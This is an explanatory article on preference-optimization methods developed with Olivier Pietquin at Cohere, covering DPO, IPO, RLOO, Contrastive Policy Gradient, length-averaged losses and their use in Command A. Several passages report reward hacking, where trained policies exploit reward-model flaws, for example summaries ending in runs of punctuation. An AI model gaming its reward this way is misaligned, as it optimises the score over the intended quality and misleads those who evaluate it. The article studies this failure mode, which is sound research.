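# Olivier Pietquin's work at Cohere on preference optimization and Contrastive Policy Gradient

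## Pietquin's year at Cohere and the methods the papers start from

Preference optimization is usually the last stage in training a large language model. Developers first train the model to continue passages from a very large body of text, then to imitate good answers to prompts, and finally to give the kind of answer that people (or some other judge) prefer. Olivier Pietquin, a reinforcement learning researcher, worked on this last stage for about a year at Cohere, a company that builds language models. The Org's *Olivier Pietquin* lists him as Director of Reinforcement Learning and Interaction Research there from December 2023 to December 2024. He came from Google DeepMind, which he had joined in 2016 before becoming the first hire of Google Brain in France, according to Earth Species Project's staff biography, *Olivier Pietquin*. He is now AI Research Director at the Earth Species Project,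 a nonprofit that applies machine learning to animal communication. The Org dates that affiliation from September 2023, so it overlapped with his job at Cohere.

In June 2024 Pietquin and his colleagues released three papers on preference optimization. Each makes a different criticism of DPO and IPO, two methods that train a model directly on pairs of ranked answers. In *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO and IPO cannot learn from arbitrary scores. In *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024) object that the length of an answer affects the training. In *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*, Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) want a model that can revise its own answers, which neither method teaches.

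Pietquin co-authored all three papers but was first author of none. Eugene Choi, Arash Ahmadian, Matthieu Geist and Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar also co-authored all three. Gheshlaghi Azar was first author of the 2023 Google DeepMind paper that introduced IPO, so the criticism of IPO comes partly from one of its inventors and is unlikely to come from a misunderstanding of the method.

The shared approach goes back further, to *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019), which presented a general theory of reinforcement learning with a penalty term that keeps the learner's behavior random or close to some earlier behavior. Many algorithms already used such penalties, each with its own derivation. Geist and colleagues showed that for a broad class of penalties the best behavior is unique, and that for the most common penalty it takes a simple exponential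 form. The Cohere papers all depend on this form, which predates the 2019 paper.

### From preferences to an objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a prompt x and two completions, or whole answers to it. A person marks which completion they prefer, y⁺, over the other, y⁻. A dataset holds many thousands of such pairs.

The usual next step is to turn these rankings into a reward R(x, y), a number that scores a whole completion. To do this, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one completion to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

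P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Reaching 100% would require an infinite difference, which causes a problem later. Developers fit a reward model, normally another language model that outputs a single number, by choosing the rewards that make the recorded preferences most likely. Only differences in reward matter, so adding the same amount to the reward of every completion of a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged.

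The language model then learns to earn a high reward. In this literature the model under training is the policy, π, and π(y) is the probability that it gives completion y. (The prompt x stays in the background from here on, to keep the formulas short.) The reference model, π_ref, is the same model before preference training. The objective is to maximize

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E[R(y)] is the average reward over completions that the policy itself writes. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over the same completions, of the log-ratio ln π(y)/π_ref(y), which records how much more likely training has made a completion. The weight β sets the price of moving. Without the penalty the policy would drift toward text on which the reward model is unreliable, and, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note, it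 could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the normalizing constant, the sum of π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) over every possible completion, which makes the probabilities add up to one. So the best policy multiplies each completion's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose there are only two completions, the reference model gives each 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The best policy generates the higher-reward one 73% of the time with β = 1 and 99.995% of the time with β = 0.1.

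The proof is short. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, rearrange the objective (with τ in place of β) until it amounts to

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximum.

### How DPO and IPO avoid the reward model

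Knowing the formula for π* does not hand anyone the policy, because nobody can compute Z. Even a one-sentence answer has far too many possible wordings to add up. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the formula for the reward:

R(y) = β ln π*(y)/π_ref(y) + β ln Z

Z is still there, but it is the same for every completion of a given prompt. Subtract the reward of y⁻ from that of y⁺ and it disappears:

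R(y⁺) − R(y⁻) = β × [ln π*(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) − ln π*(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]

The bracketed term is the log-ratio gap. It compares how much training has raised the probability of the preferred completion with how much it has raised that of the other, and computing it takes only four probabilities, two from each model. The Bradley-Terry model uses a difference of rewards, so one can replace that difference with the policy's log-ratio gap and train the policy directly, without a separate reward model or new completions. Methods that do this are called direct alignment methods. They are offline, meaning that they learn from a fixed dataset.

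DPO, short for direct preference optimization, puts the gap into the ordinary loss for fitting a Bradley-Terry model:

DPO loss = −ln σ(β × log-ratio gap)

IPO, identity preference optimization, uses a squared loss:

IPO loss = (1/2 − β × log-ratio gap)²

Grinsztajn and colleagues present the two methods as a single derivation, with a different function applied to the reward difference at the end. This makes the methods easy to compare but does not show where the 1/2 comes from.

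Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues dropped the Bradley-Terry assumption and replaced the learned reward with the probability that a completion beats a random one drawn from μ, the distribution that produced the dataset's completions. This reward always lies between 0 and 1. The exact solution still applies, so the best policy's log-ratio gap must equal the difference between the two completions' probabilities, divided by β. They proved that replacing this difference with the recorded label, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, does not change which policy minimizes the average squared error. Every pair enters twice, once in each order. The error for one copy is smallest when β times the gap is 1, and the error for the other is smallest when it is 0, so their sum is smallest at 1/2.

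A hypothetical pair of completions shows how the two losses behave. The reference model gives the preferred completion a probability of 0.02 and the other 0.04, and training has moved these to 0.03 and 0.02. The log-ratios are ln 1.5 = 0.41 and ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the gap between them is 1.10. The table covers this pair with β = 0.1, from a gap of zero at the start of training to gaps well beyond 1.10.

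| Log-ratio gap | DPO loss | IPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 1.10 | 0.640 | 0.152 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.250 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 20.25 |

The IPO loss reaches its minimum at a gap of 1/(2β), here 5, and pushes the policy back if the gap grows larger. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Its gradient shrinks, because DPO gives most weight to pairs that the policy still orders wrongly, but it never reaches zero.

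Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' main objection to DPO is that its KL penalty stops working when preferences are unanimous. If everyone in the data prefers y⁺ to y⁻, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite reward difference, and the optimal policy gives y⁻ a probability of zero whatever the value of β. Such unanimity is common in practice because datasets are small compared with the range of possible answers. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three raters will all choose it about half the time, and a single rater's preference is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF suffers less because a reward model never fits infinite rewards in practice, and this underfitting keeps the policy near the reference.

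They supported the argument with toy problems that had three or four possible actions. In one, where a single action won all its comparisons, DPO converged on that action at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when the penalty was strong. The mathematics is sound and the toy results match it. But they left training a language model to future work, so the paper does not show how much the problem matters at scale, where developers also stop training early.

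### Policy gradient and the need for fresh samples

Direct alignment was a reaction against reinforcement learning proper, whose basic tool is policy gradient. The policy writes a completion, the reward model scores it, and the update makes that completion more or less likely in proportion to the score. In symbols, the gradient of the objective is

∇J(π) = E[(R_β(y) − b) ∇ ln π(y)]

where ∇ ln π(y) is the change in the model's parameters that would make y more likely, and R_β(y) is the reward minus β times the log-ratio, so that the KL penalty counts as part of the score. The number b is the baseline. Suppose two answers score 10 and 11. With no baseline, both get a strong push upward, and a batch that happens to contain only the worse answer will make it more common. With a baseline of 10.5 the worse answer gets a small push down and the better one a small push up. The baseline does not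 alter the average update, because the probabilities of all completions always sum to one, and the average of ∇ ln π(y) over the policy's own completions is therefore zero. It only makes the update less noisy.

That last argument holds only for completions that come from the current policy. The average of ∇ ln π(y) over a fixed dataset is generally not zero, so the choice of baseline changes what the model learns. The objective also averages the reward over the policy's own completions, which change with every update. Policy gradient is therefore normally on-policy, so the model has to generate new text throughout training, which is slow and takes a lot of compute.

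The standard correction for old data is importance sampling, which weights each completion by π(y)/μ(y), its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the source of the data. A completion whose probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.1 then gets a weight of 100. As Flet-Berliac and colleagues point out, these ratios can become very large as the policy moves away from the data, and μ(y) isn't available for text that people wrote. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for RLHF, clips the ratio to limit its effect, but it still needs recent completions and usually trains an additional network to estimate the baseline.

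### "Back to Basics" and RLOO

Four months before the three papers, Pietquin co-wrote *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024), which argues that most of PPO's components are unnecessary for language models. The paper notes that PPO comes from settings such as simulated control, where a policy starts out random and one bad update can ruin it, whereas a language model is already competent when preference training begins. In the paper's experiments, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it did no harm. PPO also treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate decision and estimates the value of unfinished answers, although the reward model scores only whole ones. Reward fell as the researchers put more weight on these estimates.

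They proposed going back to REINFORCE, the plain form of policy gradient, and treating the whole completion as a single decision. Their preferred version was REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), an estimator from earlier work by Kool and colleagues. RLOO generates k completions for each prompt and weights each one by its reward minus a baseline, which is the average reward of the other k − 1. If four completions score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the baseline for the best is 2, and the four weights are −2.67, −1.33, 0 and +4. With k = 2, each weight is the difference between the two rewards, with opposite signs.

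The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH), with Pythia and Llama models of about 7 billion parameters. The evaluation measured how often GPT-4 rated each trained model's answers above the dataset's own. RAFT, one of the comparison methods, generates k new completions and fine-tunes on only the best one.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
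|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RLOO with four completions beat PPO by 10 to 32 points and DPO by 2 to 11. The largest margin over PPO may reflect a poorly tuned run, since the Llama model trained with PPO wrote answers averaging about 16 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO and 104 for DPO. RLOO's advantage over DPO depends on the extra samples, since REINFORCE with one completion per prompt lost to DPO on both dialogue tests. Ahmadian and colleagues did not check GPT-4's judgments against those of humans or study whether the policies were exploiting flaws in the reward model.

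Even so, the results were good evidence that a very simple update is enough, provided the model keeps generating new completions to learn from. RLOO still spends compute on generating these completions, and with k = 4 it generates four per prompt at every step.

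## Contrastive Policy Gradient: learning from scores instead of rankings

RLOO learns from scores but has to keep generating text. DPO and IPO learn from a fixed dataset, but they use only which completion in each pair won. Flet-Berliac and colleagues wanted a method that learns from scores without generating new text. They point out that many useful scores have nothing to do with human preferences. For example, unit tests check whether a program gives the right output, and an entailment model can check whether a source text supports a summary.

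Suppose a program's score is the share of unit tests it passes. In one pair, the programs pass 100% and 20% of the tests, and in another they pass 100% and 90%. Rankings record only which program scored higher, so DPO and IPO treat the two pairs identically, even though the lower-scoring program in the second pair is nearly correct.

### The loss

Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG) trains on a prompt, two completions y and y′ in either order, and a reward for each. Write ΔR for the reward gap, R(y) − R(y′), and g for the log-ratio gap between the same two completions. For each pair, CoPG maximizes

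ℓ = ΔR × g − (β/2) g²

(The paper has a longer, symmetrical expression that simplifies to this.) The first term grows as the policy moves probability toward the better completion, and it grows faster when the reward gap is large. The second term is a cost for moving. Completing the square gives

ℓ = [ΔR² − (ΔR − βg)²] / (2β)

Training cannot change ΔR², which depends only on the scores. Maximizing ℓ is therefore the same as minimizing

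CoPG loss = (ΔR − β × log-ratio gap)²

The loss is zero when the log-ratio gap equals ΔR/β, which is the gap for the optimal policy π*. So CoPG amounts to a regression in which the policy's log-ratio gaps are the predictions and the reward gaps are the data. Its loss differs from the IPO loss only in using the measured reward gap where IPO uses 1/2. For the two pairs of programs, with β = 0.1, CoPG's target gaps are 8 and 1, while IPO's target is 5 for both.

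### A bandit with three arms

The paper's first test is a bandit, a toy problem in which each action, or arm, gives a reward. The three arms give rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1, the reference policy picks each a third of the time, and β is 0.5. The exact solution multiplies the three reference probabilities by e⁵, e⁴ and e², so the best policy picks the arms with probabilities of about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035.

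IPO cannot use the rewards directly, so Flet-Berliac and colleagues trained it on win-or-loss labels sampled from the Bradley-Terry model. The better arm sometimes loses, which makes IPO's average target lower than its target for a single label.

| Pair of arms | Reward gap | CoPG target gap | IPO target, one label | IPO target, average over labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.24 |
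| Second and third | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.46 |
| First and third | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.64 |

A single policy can meet all of CoPG's targets because they are consistent with one another (1 and 2 add up to 3). IPO's average targets do not quite add up, so its solution is a compromise that depends on which pairs appear most often in the dataset.

The test used a deliberately unbalanced dataset of 10,000 pairs, in which the worst arm made up 70% of the first choices and 90% of the second. With those proportions, IPO's compromise gives probabilities of roughly 0.42, 0.35 and 0.22, which is closer to the reference policy than to the best one.

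Flet-Berliac and colleagues measured regret, the amount by which a policy's objective J falls short of the maximum. The untrained policy has a regret of 0.29, which CoPG reduced to zero. IPO converged to a biased solution, with a regret of about 0.15 when calculated from the probabilities above. They also ran ordinary policy gradient on the same fixed data, as if the policy had chosen the arms itself. Without a baseline, training made the policy worse. A baseline equal to the policy's expected reward helped, but the policy still converged to the wrong solution.

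### The baseline on old data

Differentiating ℓ gives the update for one pair:

∇ℓ = (R_β(y) − R_β(y′)) (∇ ln π(y) − ∇ ln π(y′))

As before, R_β is the reward minus β times the log-ratio. Averaged over a dataset, this is a policy gradient in which each completion's baseline is the average R_β of the completions it could have been paired with. It has no importance weights, so computing it doesn't require knowing μ(y).

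Importance weights correct for how often each completion appears in the data. The update doesn't need them because these frequencies don't affect where training should stop. Under the optimal policy π*, the penalty exactly offsets the differences in reward, so R_β has the same value, β ln Z, for every completion. In the bandit, that value is 2.125 for all three arms. The difference R_β(y) − R_β(y′) is then zero for every pair, and the update vanishes however often each pair occurs.

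A proof in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) explains the failure without a baseline. When all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, training on old data moves the policy toward a copy of that data, reweighted by reward. In the bandit, such a copy would pick the worst arm about 65% of the time because that arm is so common in the dataset. The paper also shows that a positive baseline pushes the policy away from the source of the data and a negative one pulls it closer, an effect that disappears when the policy and the source are the same. This supports the CoPG paper's emphasis on choosing the right baseline for old data.

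Flet-Berliac and colleagues go further and say of the baseline that "it must be this specific one." The bandit does not quite show that. The paper defines the competing baseline as the policy's expected reward without the KL penalty. For the optimal policy this is 2.318, not 2.125, so all three arms get a weight of −0.19 and the update pushes down the arm that appears most often in the data. With the penalty included, the baseline would also have been 2.125, and the update would have vanished at the optimal policy. CoPG's baseline does have a clear practical advantage, because the other completion in the pair already supplies an estimate of it, while the alternative requires new completions or a second network.

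### The theorem and its condition

The paper's main theorem is that π* is the only policy that maximizes the average of ℓ. The proof first shows that π* makes the squared error zero for every pair, so no policy can do better. It then shows that any policy with zero error must have the same probability ratio between every two completions as π*. Since each policy's probabilities add up to one, the two policies are the same.

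The second step requires the reference model and the distributions behind the two completions to have the same support, meaning that any completion possible under one is possible under the others. If the bandit data contained only the first two arms, the loss would fix the ratio between their probabilities at about 2.7 to 1. The best policy has that ratio, but so does a policy that picks the three arms with probabilities of 0.073, 0.027 and 0.900. That policy also has a loss of zero, even though it picks the worst arm 90% of the time.

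A real dataset usually has only two completions per prompt, out of an astronomical number of possible answers, so it leaves almost all of the policy unconstrained. Nothing in the loss prevents both completions from becoming less likely while some unseen text becomes more likely. DPO has the same weakness, and Le Roux and colleagues note that its objective can improve while the good answer loses probability, as long as the bad one loses more. In practice, the model starts at the reference and has to generalize from the pairs it sees, which usually keeps it sensible. The theorem shows that the loss has the right target, but whether a few tens of thousands of pairs are enough to get near that target is an empirical question.

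### Policy gradient, RLOO and IPO as special cases

CoPG turns into three older methods under particular choices of data or reward.

If both completions come from the current policy, the average CoPG update is exactly twice the ordinary policy gradient. The update expands into four terms: two multiply a completion's R_β by its own gradient, and two multiply it by the other completion's gradient. The last two average to zero, just as a baseline term does when completions are freshly sampled.

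With two completions per prompt, the CoPG update matches RLOO's for every pair, not only on average, because RLOO's baseline for each completion is the reward of the other. RLOO's derivation assumes fresh completions, but this match means that a developer can also apply the two-sample RLOO update to stored text, including text written by other models or by people, and still train toward the right policy.

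The CoPG loss becomes the IPO loss when the preferred completion gets a reward of 1/4 and the other gets −1/4, so that the reward gap is always 1/2. In this sense, IPO is a special case of CoPG that uses only which completion was preferred, not by how much.

### Tests on language models

For the main experiment, Flet-Berliac and colleagues used the TL;DR dataset. They first trained Llama2-7B, Meta's open 7-billion-parameter model, to imitate the human-written summaries, and used the result as both the starting point and the reference model. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to the human preferences in the dataset. It scored the human-preferred summary higher in 89.1% of the training pairs and 72.8% of the validation pairs.

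The researchers then treated the reward model as ground truth. They trained CoPG on its scores, and for DPO and IPO they relabeled each pair so that the higher-scoring summary was the preferred one. All three methods therefore had the same goal. Training ran for two passes over the preference pairs, about 1,200 steps. At regular intervals, the researchers had each model summarize posts from the validation set and recorded the average reward.

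They tried six values of β for each method. CoPG worked well between 0.03 and 0.1 and did best at 0.06. At higher values, the policy stayed too close to the reference to gain much. At the lowest value, training became unstable and the reward fell, but the validation loss did not reveal the problem. Anyone who trains offline could miss such a failure, since detecting it required generating text and scoring it.

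CoPG reached the highest reward on 1,024 validation prompts, and did so fastest, when each method used its best β (0.06 for CoPG, 0.1 for DPO and 0.01 for IPO). IPO came second and DPO last.

DPO came last, although in theory it should recover the reward when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The paper attributes this to DPO being trained only on a binary label, which discards the size of the reward gap, so that it would need many rankings of the same pair to estimate the gap. The label does discard this information, but the explanation does not fully fit the experiment. The reward model always prefers the summary with the higher score, so ranking a pair again would give the same label. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had shown that DPO's KL penalty stops working when preferences are unanimous, as they are here, and this may well have contributed to the result.

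The researchers got a similar result when they repeated the procedure on the HH dialogues and plotted reward against KL divergence from the reference model during training. CoPG earned more reward than IPO or DPO at a lower KL, and DPO drifted to a high KL most easily. This is stronger evidence than the reward curves alone, because a method can always gain some reward by moving further from the reference. But each method ran at only one value of β, the one with the highest final reward, so the plot doesn't show the best trade-off each method can achieve.

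The comparison also favors CoPG by design, because CoPG trained on the same score used to evaluate it, while DPO and IPO trained only on the order of the scores. The result shows that discarding the scores hurts when the aim is to raise them, but not that the summaries were better, since the researchers did not ask people or another model to compare them. They did notice signs of reward hacking, where a policy exploits flaws in the reward model, toward the end of training. They print DPO and CoPG summaries of two posts. One of the DPO summaries ends in several lines of alternating question marks and exclamation marks. The CoPG summaries read normally, but two posts are little evidence.

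Flet-Berliac and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a reliable reward and that only the KL penalty protects against a bad one. They also did not test CoPG with fresh completions, so the paper has no comparison with PPO or RLOO on language models. Although unit tests were part of the motivation, the only reward they tried on a language model was learned from preferences, which is where DPO and IPO should do best. They expected CoPG to have a larger advantage with other rewards.

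### Command A and later work

Cohere soon used the method in a product, Command A, a model with 111 billion parameters. *Command A* (2025) describes the model's training and lists Pietquin, who had left Cohere by then, in the acknowledgments. Cohere used CoPG wherever it had a reward to optimize. It also extended the loss from two completions to any number k by adding up the squared errors of all the pairs and dividing by k − 1. With fresh completions from the current policy, this is RLOO for any k.

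The use on code is the closest to what the CoPG paper had in mind. The reward was the share of unit tests that a program passed, with at least four tests per problem and a reward of −1 if the answer contained no valid code. Cohere trained offline on these scores together with preference pairs about style and formatting, with β = 0.06. It took three extra measures to keep training stable:

- Training started from a merged model, whose parameters were a weighted average of several models' parameters.
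- Some of the training steps were ordinary supervised learning on high-quality code.
- At the end, Cohere merged the trained model with the one it had started from.

The CoPG paper called the method as simple and stable as direct alignment. It evidently needed some help at this scale, although Cohere does not report results for DPO or IPO on the same task.

Cohere also used CoPG offline for mathematical reasoning and for agentic tool use, in which a model calls search engines or other software over several steps. The tool-use data included preference judgments, each decided by majority vote among at least three annotators. If Cohere recorded these as plain wins and losses, CoPG's loss was the same as IPO's up to a choice of scale, so its ability to use scores made no difference for those judgments.

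The final stage of training, which Cohere calls polishing, used CoPG. The company first fine-tuned the model on the best of four answers to each prompt, as ranked by a reward model. It then alternated between offline training with SRPO, the same group's self-revision method, and online training with CoPG, which used two new completions per prompt. This continued until human ratings stopped improving. Cohere found that when one phase made the model worse in some respect, the next usually repaired it. Human annotators compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 800 prompts, before and after polishing. In the table, a tie counts as half a win.

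| Type of prompt | Win rate before polishing | Win rate after polishing |
|---|---|---|
| General | 43.2% | 50.4% |
| Reasoning | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| Code | 30.0% | 46.8% |

These gains are large and were measured by human judgment, which the CoPG paper lacked. However, they came from the whole stage, and Cohere did not publish a run without CoPG or with another algorithm. The online phase is also weak evidence for what is new in CoPG, because with two fresh completions per prompt the update is the same as RLOO's. CoPG adds the ability to learn from old data, which Cohere relied on in the offline training for code, reasoning and tools.

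*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (Alazraki, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also adapted the loss to online training and used it to raise scores from language models acting as judges.

TOPR, a method from Le Roux and colleagues, learns from old data without a KL penalty. It brings back importance weights, but only for completions with a negative reward, and caps them at one. As a bad answer becomes unlikely under the current policy, its weight shrinks toward zero, so the update stops pushing it down. Without this shrinking weight, plain policy gradient on old data can keep lowering the probability of a bad answer indefinitely and eventually ruin the model. CoPG avoids the same problem through its KL penalty, which gives every pair a finite target gap. Le Roux and colleagues object that KL penalties slow learning and add a setting to tune. They also found that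 the best baseline depends on more than the average reward, because on old data the baseline controls the balance between good and bad examples.

Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR on grade-school math problems with Llama 3 8B. As the policy moved away from the source of the data, plain policy gradient got much worse and PPO stopped improving. DPO did better but ended well below TOPR. They left CoPG out because they considered its baseline to make it similar to DPO and IPO. Answers to these problems are either right or wrong, so the reward is nearly binary and CoPG would have had little extra information to use anyway.

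## Averaging log-likelihoods to remove the effect of length

CoPG changes the target for the log-ratio gap, while Grinsztajn and colleagues keep the targets of DPO and IPO and change how they measure the gap. In supervised training, developers average the loss over tokens, so a long example doesn't produce a larger loss just because it is long. DPO and IPO instead use the log-likelihood of the whole completion, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its magnitude grows with length.

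Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.05 in two completions, one of 20 tokens and one of 60. Their log-ratios are then 1 and 3. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss is 0.598 if people preferred the longer completion (a gap of +2) and 0.798 if they preferred the shorter one (a gap of −2). This difference comes only from length, because training changed every token equally. Averaging over tokens makes both log-ratios 0.05, so the gap is zero and the loss is 0.693 whichever completion people preferred.

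When the preferred completions in a dataset tend to be longer, summing also lets the policy widen most gaps by making all long text slightly more likely, without learning what made those completions better.

However, the sum correctly shows that the 60-token completion has become e³, or about 20, times more likely. The derivation of DPO and IPO calls for sums because the KL penalty applies to the probabilities of whole completions. In supervised training, the loss is linear in the log-likelihood, so dividing by length only changes how much weight each example gets. But DPO and IPO put the log-likelihoods inside a nonlinear function, so averaging changes the solution itself and needs a separate justification.

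### The averaging operator

Grinsztajn and colleagues define an operator F that turns any policy π into another policy:

Fπ(y) = π(y)^(1/|y|) / Z_F

Here |y| is the number of tokens in y, and Z_F makes the probabilities add up to one. The numerator is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For a completion of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.08, the ordinary probability is 0.04 and the geometric mean is 0.2. The logarithm of the geometric mean is the average of the tokens' log-probabilities, which the method needs.

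The derivation has three steps:

1. Apply F to the reference model.
2. Find the best policy for the reward with this averaged reference, using the exponential formula from the start of the derivation of DPO.
3. Undo F to return to an ordinary policy.

The result is a policy π that satisfies

π(y)^(1/|y|) = π_ref(y)^(1/|y|) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z combines the normalizing constants from all the steps. Solving for the reward gives

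R(y) = β × (1/|y|) ln π(y)/π_ref(y) + β ln Z

This is the equation behind DPO with an added division by |y|. Z cancels as before, so the averaged versions of DPO and IPO use the original formulas with each log-ratio divided by the length of its completion.

The paper's formula for the third step contains an error. It tries to undo F by raising each probability to the power |y| and rescaling, but this does not recover the original policy when lengths differ. For example, if two completions of one and two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the formula gives about 0.55 and 0.45. The error does not affect the losses, which follow from the equation for π above and do not use this formula.

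Z_F is also finite only if completions have a maximum length. The number of possible completions grows exponentially with length, but their geometric means do not shrink fast enough to offset this growth, so the sum over all lengths diverges. Real systems cap the length, so this restricts the theory more than its use.

Averaging was already in use, and the paper's contribution is to derive it. The paper names two precedents: RRHF, which trains a model to rank completions by their average log-likelihood, and Hugging Face's code for IPO.

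### What the averaged loss optimizes

Grinsztajn and colleagues call the optimization length-agnostic and the final solution length-aware. They do not write that solution out, but one can infer it from their equation for the reward:

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(|y| (R(y) − b)/β)

The constant b depends on the prompt and makes the probabilities add up to one. The ordinary solution multiplies the probabilities of completions with the same reward by the same factor. Here the factor also depends on length, which multiplies the difference between the reward and b. With β = 3 and a reward 0.15 above b, a 20-token completion becomes 2.7 times more likely and a 60-token completion 20 times more likely. With a reward 0.15 below b, the factors are 0.37 and 0.05.

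Averaging therefore removes length from the loss but makes the optimal policy depend on it. The ordinary KL penalty depends on a completion's total change in log-probability, regardless of the number of tokens. The averaged penalty depends on the change per token, so a long completion's log-probability can change more in total for the same penalty. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) describes the same trade-off for reinforcement learning with a penalty on each token. Summing the penalty gives it an effective weight of β times the length, while averaging removes that dependence and makes β easier to tune. Neither choice is neutral about length, and which produces better answers can't be determined from the mathematics alone.

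### Results on summaries

Grinsztajn and colleagues compared DPO and IPO with their averaged versions on the TL;DR summaries, scoring the output with a learned reward model, as in the CoPG experiments. All four methods ended with similar rewards. During the first one and a half passes over the data, the averaged versions produced higher-reward summaries at a given length. After that, they showed stronger reward hacking, including endless punctuation at the end of summaries.

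The early advantage is consistent with averaging preventing the model from using length as a shortcut. But a developer would have to stop training in time to benefit from it, and the evidence comes from one dataset and a reward model, with no human ratings.

The printed examples do not clearly support the account of reward hacking. The longest run of question marks and exclamation marks comes from ordinary DPO. Some early outputs from the averaged models are about the wrong subject. For example, a 19-year-old woman asks whether to end a relationship of three and a half years, and the summary from averaged IPO describes a man whose girlfriend left him after two years. Either the model ignored the post or the paper's examples are mixed up.

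The paper is also inconsistent about β. In the text, the best value rises about tenfold with averaging, but in the appendix it rises thirtyfold, from 0.1 to 3 for DPO and from 0.01 to 0.3 for IPO. The larger figure makes sense because dividing the log-ratios by length shrinks them, and β has to grow by a factor of roughly the typical length to compensate, which is a few dozen tokens for these summaries. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes this a rule by multiplying β by the median response length, which turns a β of 0.05 into 18.2 and 13.6 on two datasets with longer answers. A comparison that adds averaging without raising β therefore also weakens the penalty a great deal.

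### When a larger gap stops helping

The late reward hacking fits a pattern that Cohere researchers, including Geist, studied a few months later. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) examined whether a model improves as it makes preferred completions more likely and widens the gap in likelihood between them and the others. They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which stops widening the gap once it is large enough. They ran each method at six settings, then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

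The best models had neither the highest likelihood for preferred completions nor the widest gaps. For DPO and IPO, very wide gaps were associated with lower win rates after about 1,000 steps. A curve that rises and then falls fitted the relationship between likelihood and win rate with about a quarter less error than a straight line. Models with higher likelihoods did better on factual questions, while those with somewhat lower likelihoods produced more varied output and, up to a point, won more often.

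Shi and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a judge. They measured the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which is high when the model spreads its probability evenly among them. With DPO and IPO, entropy first rose and then fell, and it often began to fall when the win rate did. With the hinge loss, the warning sign was a fall in the ten tokens' combined probability.

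The study found no significant correlation between the likelihood of preferred completions and the length of the model's output (r = −0.11 for the smaller model and 0.20 for the larger). This doesn't test the effect of averaging, since the researchers did not compare summed and averaged versions of the same loss. They used sums for DPO and IPO, and averages for the hinge loss because it performed better that way. So averaging was not yet the default for DPO and IPO, even among Cohere's researchers.

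### SimPO and length-normalized DPO

A month before the Cohere paper, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, had proposed a loss that also averages log-likelihoods but drops the reference model:

SimPO loss = −ln σ(β × [ln π(y⁺)/|y⁺| − ln π(y⁻)/|y⁻|] − γ)

The margin γ is the amount by which the preferred completion's score should exceed the other completion's. Averaging matters more in SimPO than in DPO because long completions have much lower log-likelihoods than short ones even before training, and SimPO has no reference model to cancel the difference.

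Meng and colleagues later added averaging to DPO, which gives the same loss as the Cohere paper's averaged DPO. They tested it on the Base and Instruct versions of Mistral 7B. For Base, they used an existing preference dataset, UltraFeedback. For Instruct, they had the model write five answers to each prompt, scored them with another model, and paired the best with the worst. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

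| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| DPO with averaging | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without averaging | 11.9% | 19.1% |

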